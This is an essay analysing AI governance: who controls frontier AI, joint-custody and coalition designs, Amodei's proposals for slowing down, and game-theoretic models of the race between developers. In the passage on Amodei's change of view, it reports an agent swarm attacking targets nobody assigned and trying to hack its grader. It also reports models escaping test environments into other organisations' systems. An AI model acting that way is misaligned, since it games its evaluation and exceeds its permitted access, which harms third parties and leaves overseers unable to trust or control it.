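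The actor that controls an AI system may be an informal faction within an organisation. If five engineers at a laboratory can copy or retrain its best model without anyone noticing, those five hold the capability, even if the laboratory has a board, a regulator and thousands of staff. How widely control is spread therefore depends on how many independent people or institutions could stop a harmful use, and whether they would know about it in time, rather than on how many organisations have advanced AI.

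An alliance raises the same issue at a larger scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership whose members would jointly buy a world-leading computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. Members could use the model over a network or send copies to licensed organisations in each country. Whoever runs the cluster could cut off an ally that has only network access, while an ally with its own copy could act without the others. Neither arrangement requires the members to agree before anyone uses the model, and a country outside the alliance may see the whole group as a single actor.

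### Many competing holders

One way to prevent a monopoly is to let many parties have the most capable systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across those countries. Competitors can then expose each other's abuses, and a government that loses one supplier can turn to another.

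Open-weight release goes furthest toward keeping AI out of any single actor's hands. No company can take an open-weight model away from a newspaper or an opposition party, and outside researchers can examine it for secret loyalties. But it spreads power less evenly than it seems to, because someone with one graphics card can't run as many copies as a company with a hundred thousand chips, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. If developers keep their best systems private, they still have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

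Wide release also lets anyone misuse a model. Patell and Guest note that people with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against broad restrictions on access, accepts that open models aren't intrinsically safe. And competition among many developers can push each to take more risks.

### Joint custody

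Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers the most detailed design for joint custody, as a tentative best guess. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban other frontier training in their territories and hire one or more companies to do the work. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the model's parameters and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock the model unless six of the nine agreed. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and every founding country's leaders would have access to switches that could shut them down.

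Votes would be divided less equally, with the United States holding 52% and the other eight founders sharing 15%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what rules the model follows and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends this division on the grounds that an international project can bring most of its benefits even if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions. Letting the United States run the project from day to day should also make it more feasible and less bureaucratic. The design would fail if the United States could pass off a major decision as a routine one.

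If it worked, the arrangement would stop an American president from using the system against other countries, or against Americans, without the consent of at least five foreign governments. The founders could still act together against everyone else. Forethought concedes that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. The plan offers countries that stop frontier training a share of the profits, restricted access to the models and a promise to respect their sovereignty. China could join, but not as a founder, and might choose to race instead.

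Joint custody has practical weaknesses too. Each additional country adds a place where a spy could steal the model and a government that could delay an urgent decision. Any founder could use its switch as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Once six founders have unlocked the model, the protection depends on hardware that prevents the model's operators from keeping a copy.

The plan's precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats it as proof that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. Intelsat is evidence that such a project can work as a business, but much weaker evidence that members would keep sharing control, because one member could not have dominated the rest by seizing the satellites.

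### One holder under visible constraints

The remaining route is to accept that one country may get far ahead and try to limit what it can do with its lead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use advanced AI to destroy their sovereignty. They mainly want to prevent war, because a country that expects to lose its independence might attack before the American lead becomes decisive.

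A government's promise not to use a decisive advantage aggressively is weak on its own. Let G be what an aggressive government would gain by using its advantage, and m the damage to its reputation from breaking its word. The promise is credible only if m ≥ G, and a decisive advantage could make G enormous. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help either. If m is instead the amount spent, the money is gone whatever the government does next, so it compares G − m with −m and still prefers to attack. A government with bad intentions would willingly spend the money to look peaceful while it waited.

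Patell and Guest give two reasons why this problem is worse with AI. Penalties that seem large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, through an election or because power alters what leaders want, so even an honest promise may not last.

The stronger proposals would limit what the holder of advanced AI can do. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. Weapons could have built-in limits, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, even when their operators order it. Each idea depends on verification that doesn't yet exist, because rivals would need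 to know that no hidden system lacked the constraint and that a constrained system wouldn't help build an unconstrained successor.

Nearer-term measures are more modest. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Congress would need to word that requirement carefully. An earlier war powers bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled attack might involve no service members and be over within days.

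These measures may still be worthwhile because rivals don't need complete reassurance. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that goes to war early suffers harm c, while one that waits and loses its sovereignty suffers a greater harm L. If the rival thinks the probability of that loss is p, it should wait as long as pL < c. If losing its sovereignty would be ten times as bad as war, the threshold for p is 10%. A rival might see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 20% chance that the United States would use it for conquest. In that case p is 5%, so the rival waits. Modest evidence of restraint could keep p below the threshold. But if the rival were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the same 20% chance of conquest would be enough to justify war.

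Visible constraints can therefore reduce the risk of war between states, but they leave the capability with one country. They also do little to protect that country's citizens unless the constraints apply at home. A model that refuses to attack foreign governments might still help a president ignore Congress.

### The vulnerable world objection

The main objection to spreading capability is that some technologies may be too dangerous for many people to have. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that world, banning the materials or keeping the method secret would fail, and sooner or later people would start destroying cities.

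Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in major ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers the present world vulnerable because states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack, no global institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million.

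If enough people have the means to cause a disaster, one becomes likely even when each person is very unlikely to cause it. If each of N people independently has a probability q of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at one in a million, a million people give a 63% chance of disaster and five million give more than 99%. This overstates the risk if most attempts would fail, but AI could make attempts more likely to succeed by giving an amateur the skills of an expert team.

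Persuading some of the willing attackers to change their minds would achieve little. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could vary by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce this kind of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%.

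Spreading capability among several states prevents a monopoly, but it also makes preemptive war possible. If a technology gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first, two governments that would both prefer peace may each attack out of fear of the other. Bostrom lists AI as one possible source of such a technology.

Bostrom argues that only very effective policing and strong global governance would protect against most of these dangers. As an example of such policing, he describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers intervene if they see anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He doesn't recommend it, and says he is leaving aside most of the arguments against surveillance and world government. He also notes that one superpower strong enough to impose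 its will in an emergency could, in theory, provide the global protection. Opponents of a single holder want to prevent that concentration of power.

### Defence first, and the limits of one guardian

The economist Robin Hanson, responding to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

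The danger may also come from particular uses of AI rather than from AI as a whole. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials and equipment as well as advice, so governments can control the materials and equipment instead of the AI. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA as a service, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. If such controls worked, many people could have capable AI without being able to turn its advice into a biological weapon. The controls would not prevent an attack that needed only software.

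Defence-first development follows a principle Bostrom stated in 2002, of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Applied to AI, this could mean giving a model that finds software flaws to the people who maintain power grids and hospitals before anyone else can use it. The world is exposed from when attackers get a capability until defences are ready, so delaying release and speeding up defence both shorten that period. Some capabilities might then not need to stay in a few hands permanently, because one that is dangerous this year could be safe to publish later.

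This approach has limits. An attacker needs only one weakness, so defenders have to cover all of them. Bostrom says the principle is not a solution by itself if destruction would still have the advantage once technology is fully mature. Widely releasing a capability that gives destruction such a lasting advantage would be a mistake however long the developer waited.

The objection is therefore strongest against open release of the most dangerous systems, but it doesn't show that one guardian would be safe. A guardian able to stop every attack could also stop every protest. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. The risk accumulates even if the guardian starts out well. If it had a 1% chance each year of turning abusive, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so within 50 years, and by then it might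 be impossible to replace.

Some people accept this danger because advanced AI could make the world so rich that even a selfish ruler could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost. That may be true, but people would have those comforts only as long as the ruler chose to provide them, because they would have no way to insist on them.

Preventing attacks doesn't require one actor to control everything. The body that monitors for dangerous training runs doesn't need to own the most capable models, and several bodies can share the monitoring. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that no single government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over enforcing controls built into AI chips. If a few actors held the most capable models and inspected one another, far fewer people would have the means to cause a disaster than under open release, and someone could still resist an actor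 that tried to take over. But these actors could also collude, or be drawn into the kind of war that Bostrom fears.

Developers have reason to be cautious about releasing AI models because nobody can recall a model once it is published. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the publication of catastrophically dangerous models and the spread of AI hardware among the events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later. Holding a model back keeps open the option of publishing it later, but only while somebody outside the company or government that holds it can still force its release.

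## The case for slowing down only as far as the lead allows

A capability limit requires a developer to build less capable systems than it could, and a rule against monopoly requires it to share what it could otherwise keep. If a rival doesn't do the same, the restriction mainly changes who is ahead. Some people conclude that a restriction that rivals ignore is worse than none, and that the more trusted actor should slow down only as far as its lead allows.

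Suppose a careful developer is a year ahead of a careless one. If neither slows down, the careful developer reaches dangerous capability first but has to rush. If both slow down, the careful developer still gets there first and has more time to prepare. But if only the careful developer slows down, and it delays by 18 months, the careless one gets there six months before it. The example depends on the assumptions that the rival would carry on regardless and that it matters who gets there first. People who think nobody could control a superintelligence reject the second assumption, and Scher and colleagues want a worldwide halt for this reason.

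### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Amodei judges any proposed delay by what developers would do with the extra time. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 failed this test because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. If developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

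This test undervalues the measures proposed in the 2023 letter. Auditors, shared safety protocols and inspection methods take years to build, and much of that work can be done without a dangerous model to study. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of going slower.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind in 2026. One was recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. The other was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that scored its performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could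 take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That is a lot to infer from one incident that did little damage, but other companies have had similar, less severe failures. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

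### Three steps and five principles for law

Amodei's September plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Bank regulators similarly place supervisors inside some banks. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work.

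In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order.

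These three measures affect the lead differently. Evaluators delay a company only a little. Coordination among democracies uses up some of their lead over China, because China isn't slowing down with them. An agreement that China kept would let everyone slow down without changing who was ahead.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block internal training as well as public release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A "speed limit" would prevent full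 recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. The last principle would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. This would interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Research would continue with older models, so a 60-day wait would probably delay the next generation by less than 60 days. For the last principle, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes capability thresholds rather than a fixed rate of progress. These would block the training or deployment of any model without matching gains in safety and security.

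Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Safety and security researchers can use the new model during the wait. A company acting alone loses ground to every competitor, so it has reason to choose a shorter wait than it would accept under a law that applied to all of them. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He also argues against relying on self-regulation, because one company that defects can put the public at risk.

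### Chip controls and the two scenarios for 2028

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. But his objection depends largely on who else would stop. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would accept a verifiable global freeze that included China. *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying the chances of China joining are "very low", "but we should try".

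Amodei supports export controls to address the fear that domestic rules would let China catch up. He would also block Chinese companies from remotely using data centres elsewhere, improve security for model parameters and research secrets, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Some restricted technology still gets past the controls, but if they slow China's progress at all, they give American developers more time to spend on safety.

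This plan rests on a belief that a long lead in AI would decide most other contests between states. In his June essay, Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

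Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two futures. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to set international rules, strengthen their cyber defences and bargain with Beijing from a strong position.

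In the second future, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies have kept up through smuggled chips, foreign data centres, distillation and the use of American models in their own research, and Washington has relaxed some controls. China also puts AI to use faster at home, so it gains more, economically and militarily, from its slightly weaker models. It sells other countries cheap systems that run on older chips. Its hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries.

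Anthropic argues that a close race would also weaken safety because companies would hurry their products to market and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, it reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse and disclosure, and are weaker evidence of which country would be better at controlling a superintelligence, a problem that nobody has solved.

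The scenarios leave out important possibilities, such as China attacking the data centres in response to falling further behind, or the two governments agreeing to slow down together. A long lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to take more care. In its scenario, Anthropic describes the lead as time to set rules, but also urges the United States to adopt AI faster and sell more of it abroad. In his pacing essays, Amodei is more specific and proposes going slower during that time.

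### How long the lead is and how much delay it allows

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but said all such estimates are necessarily uncertain. Parekh reports Amodei's November estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

Analysts usually estimate the lead in months by comparing test scores. They take the follower's best model and find out how long ago the leader had one that did equally well. The estimate depends on which tests they choose, and it misses any model that a company has kept to itself. Anthropic's pause on general releases could therefore make the American lead look shorter than it is.

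Other estimates compare compute. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that the United States has ten times as much compute as China and that its advantage is growing. Anthropic cites a study that puts the ratio at roughly 11 if Washington tightens its controls. It also cites an analysis of company plans that projects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

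If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, the rate given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of roughly eight months (log 10 ÷ log 30 of a year). This falls within Amodei's range, but it assumes that both countries have equally good methods and devote the same share of their chips to their best model. With faster progress, the same advantage would be worth fewer months.

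Chinese laboratories often release capable models with open weights. When they release their best models, the lead over China is also roughly the time before anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. But Anthropic notes that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open release. If that continues, open-weight models could fall further behind the frontier even while China's private models catch up.

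How much time could a lead of this size buy? Suppose the leader would need D months at full speed to reach some dangerous level of capability, and its rival would need D + L months. If the leader adds a delay of x months, it still arrives first only if

D + x < D + L, or x < L.

To stay ahead, the leader can delay by no more than its lead, whether it stops completely for a time or works more slowly throughout. If its lead is L months and it wants to finish R months ahead, it can delay by at most L − R months. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, a leader that wants to finish 3 months ahead can delay by at most 3 to 9 months. A six-week pretraining delay uses about an eighth of a 12-month lead, or nearly a quarter of a 6-month one.

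Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is more than the present lead allows. If something slowed the rival by y months, the limit would rise to L + y − R. Either chip controls, which don't require China's consent, or a treaty, which does, could slow China in this way, and his plan needs at least one of them to work. Pursuing both may be difficult, because China has less reason to trust a treaty offer from the United States while the United States is trying to cut off its supply of chips. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. China would have more to gain from restraining a stronger America, but it would also have more reason to refuse a limit that left it permanently behind.

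The calculation may exaggerate how much a delay would shrink the lead. It treats the rival's speed as independent of the leader's, but Anthropic says Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distilling American models. If American companies release less or improve their models more slowly, Chinese laboratories have less to copy and slow down too. Many safety rules would also shrink the lead less than an outright delay. A rule that took 5% of American compute for testing would reduce a tenfold compute advantage only to 9.5-fold.

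### Rejecting any slowdown

Some officials and business leaders think even this much restraint is a mistake. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's September proposal, and Parekh writes that Washington then called it a hoax. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and says AI companies should police themselves.

The case against any slowdown rests on uncertainty about the lead. Nobody knows whether the United States is 12 months ahead or three, so a delay that looks short enough could lose the race. If recursive self-improvement makes each month worth more than the last, the United States might never catch up. Laws are also hard to adjust. Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI changes beyond recognition, so a waiting period written for a 12-month lead might still be in force when the lead had shrunk to two. Companies, meanwhile,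 have commercial reasons to be careful. Huang says that "Safety is how trust is earned" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

This reasoning assumes that a lost lead is permanent and that a country can recover from an accident. People who fear loss of control think an accident could be just as permanent, and they see uncertainty about the technology as a reason to go slower. Customers can also punish only the failures they find out about, and they couldn't tell that a company had rushed the training of its next model. The chance that the lead is shorter than it looks supports keeping a larger reserve, but it doesn't justify setting x at zero unless there might be no lead at all.

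The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, largely follows the view that companies should police themselves. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

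1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

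The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could dismiss its outside auditor without breaking any rule the accord created. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it.

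Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who had objected to slowing down, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the rest of his programme requires legislation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

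### Whether racing defeats itself

People who want to protect the lead assume that having it makes a country safer. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and work out what follows.

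One consequence is the danger of a pre-emptive attack, which also worries Patell and Guest. China might strike the data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. Working in secret might also avoid it, but a project on this scale would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would mean a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Good security doesn't remove the danger either, because if China can't keep pace by stealing the research, it has more reason to attack.

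Under the same assumptions, losing control is more likely. Gradual progress would let other countries keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires capability to grow extremely fast. Safety researchers would then have the least time to develop new methods, and a system able to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. If its makers kept control, they would have the same advantage over their own legislature and courts as over foreign armies.

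Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Suppose each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which contradicts its definition of the game.) If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better if q is more than one in nine.

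That low threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 for mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each government would need to think the other more likely than not to hold back. Restraint fails in another of the paper's examples. A government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, an outcome it considers equally disastrous, so it builds. Verification would have to reduce the 20% to less than 10% to change that decision.

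Neither the paper nor Amodei expects the United States to hold back while China races, but they disagree about what to do until there is an agreement. Amodei would lengthen the lead and negotiate from strength. Katzke and Futerman think that pursuing a decisive lead creates the danger it is supposed to prevent, although they don't object to a general technological advantage. It is unclear which kind of lead Anthropic's plan calls for. Its *2028* says that the competition has no finish line, which suggests an ordinary advantage, but Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen describes a decisive one. Patell and Guest's doubts about whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence weaken the case both for racing and for attacking first.

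### Who decides which actor to trust

Any actor in the lead can easily support a rule that the more trusted actor should keep its lead, because it can name itself as the more trusted one. Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States. Anthropic's case against the Chinese government rests on censorship, mass surveillance in Xinjiang and the hacking of foreign companies and agencies. The hacking threatens other countries. Repression at home is a strong reason not to want that government's rules to spread, but it doesn't show that the government would use AI to conquer anyone.

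In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts more about the dangers of a Chinese lead than he demonstrates. Amodei would need to say which capabilities the lead covers, how long it must last and how a slightly better model leads to military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make all of those factors irrelevant.

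The same doubt applies to companies. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower one. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that competition can push companies to take more risks, but he questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's November principles partly address this concern by giving the government power to block a model. They don't settle who would write the thresholds, and frontier companies know more about the technology than any regulator does. Announcing restraint also didn't obviously hurt Anthropic with investors, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait.

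Amodei defends Anthropic's position with a strategy he calls the race to the top, in which a leading company attracts staff and customers by adopting good safety practices, and competitors copy it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit isn't worth the speedup, because Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low and a company can set an example from second place. If he is right, a trusted actor that insists on staying first adds to the competitive pressure it says it is responding to.

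The claim that rivals won't cooperate also needs evidence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, mocks the heads of AI companies for treating an agreement with China's leader as out of reach, asking whether none of them has his phone number or anything he wants. Private executives can't sign treaties, so the point applies more strongly to governments. The White House has taken some first steps, including moving in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

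### States outside the coalition

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Jordan Ryan objects that the dangers of AI don't stop at such a coalition's borders. A biological weapon made with AI would kill people whether or not their government belonged. Ryan's practical argument is that verification requires inspectors to see the places where the danger is, and some of those will be in countries the coalition excludes. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Nuclear safeguards were designed for rivals as well as friends, and Ryan thinks AI needs institutions just as broad.

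He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability. He also wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set testing standards. Many of these are developing countries with weak cyber defences and hospitals that couldn't cope with a sudden epidemic. Arms-control specialists would design inspections that work between governments that distrust each other. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

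Ryan wrote in June, before Amodei made talks with authoritarian governments one of his three steps. Their remaining disagreement is about when to involve outsiders. Amodei would start with countries that already trust one another and put those that stay outside at a disadvantage, which could produce common rules sooner. Ryan would involve outsiders from the beginning. His approach is slower, and a body that needed the consent of many governments might never restrict anything. But if a coalition waits until its lead is secure to approach China, China may by then have built its own chips and have no reason to join.

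The two approaches can overlap, because the United States and China can work on inspection methods before settling who belongs to a coalition. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Neither government would have to slow down first, so the work would not reduce the United States' lead.

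## When ignoring a restriction pays

A limit on AI will last only while each side expects to do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this holds. The answer depends largely on how dangerous each side thinks racing is, since a side that breaks the limit gains if both think the danger is small but mostly endangers itself if both think it is large.

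### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race to superintelligence. If one wins safely, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets nothing. If both hold back, each gets 6, because they share the gains of slower and safer progress but give up the chance to dominate. If there is a catastrophe, both lose 100, whoever causes it. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.

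If only one actor races, it causes a catastrophe with probability p and otherwise wins. If both race, they cause one with probability q, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. The table gives A's expected payoff, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | A's expected payoff | p = q = 2% | p = q = 10% | p = 10%, q = 15% |
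|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A races, B holds back | 10 − 110p | 7.8 | −1 | −1 |
| A holds back, B races | −100p | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| Both race | 5 − 105q | 2.9 | −5.5 | −10.75 |

If B holds back, A can take a certain 6 or gamble by racing. The gamble gains A another 4 if it succeeds and loses it 106 if it fails. Racing therefore pays only if 10 − 110p > 6, which means p < 4/110, or about 3.6%. For any value of winning W and of joint restraint R, the condition is

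p < (W − R)/(W + 100).

If B races, A does better by racing too when 5 − 105q > −100p, or q < (5 + 100p)/105.

With both risks at 2%, A should race whatever B does, since racing gives A 7.8 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 2.9 instead of −2 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2.9 when they could have had 6. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worth little unless something outside the game changes the payoffs. A defector gains only 1.8 by breaking the agreement, so a guaranteed penalty larger than that would remove the temptation.

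With both risks at 10%, if B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back too and −1 by racing. But if B races, A loses less by racing as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see between the United States and China has the same structure. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, meaning neither side gains by changing course alone. If A thinks B will hold back with probability h, holding back is worth 6h − 10(1 − h) and racing is worth −h − 5.5(1 − h), so A should hold back if h is above about 39%.

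If two racers create a 15% risk and one creates 10%, A should hold back even when it is sure that B will race. Racing would give A a chance of winning, but the extra danger would outweigh that benefit. Holding back becomes the better choice once q, the risk with two racers, passes 14.3%. Two racers could be this much more dangerous because they hurry each other, or because each builds its own system and either one could escape control. If each system had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 19%. If both would fail for the same reasons, q would stay close to 10%.

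Carlsmith uses a similar argument against the common assumption that AI development must be a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines a country that expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If the rival is going to rush, the country has a strong reason to rush too. But if the eventual risk would be only 10% with neither rushing, then rushing against a patient rival adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a better position in the surviving world may not be worth that. Carlsmith argues that people who assume a prisoner's dilemma may bring about the race they expect, since in a stag hunt, believing that a rival will defect is itself a reason to defect. He doesn't claim that the incentives favour slowing down overall.

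*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same kind of threshold but gives a joint pause a value of zero. A country should then hold back against a patient rival if the risk is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from catastrophe. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

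The payoff for losing the race appears in neither formula, because a country whose rival is holding back can't lose. Fear of a Chinese victory therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make restraint more fragile. If losing were worth −5 instead of 0 in the 10% game, A would need to be about 49% sure that B would hold back, up from 39%.

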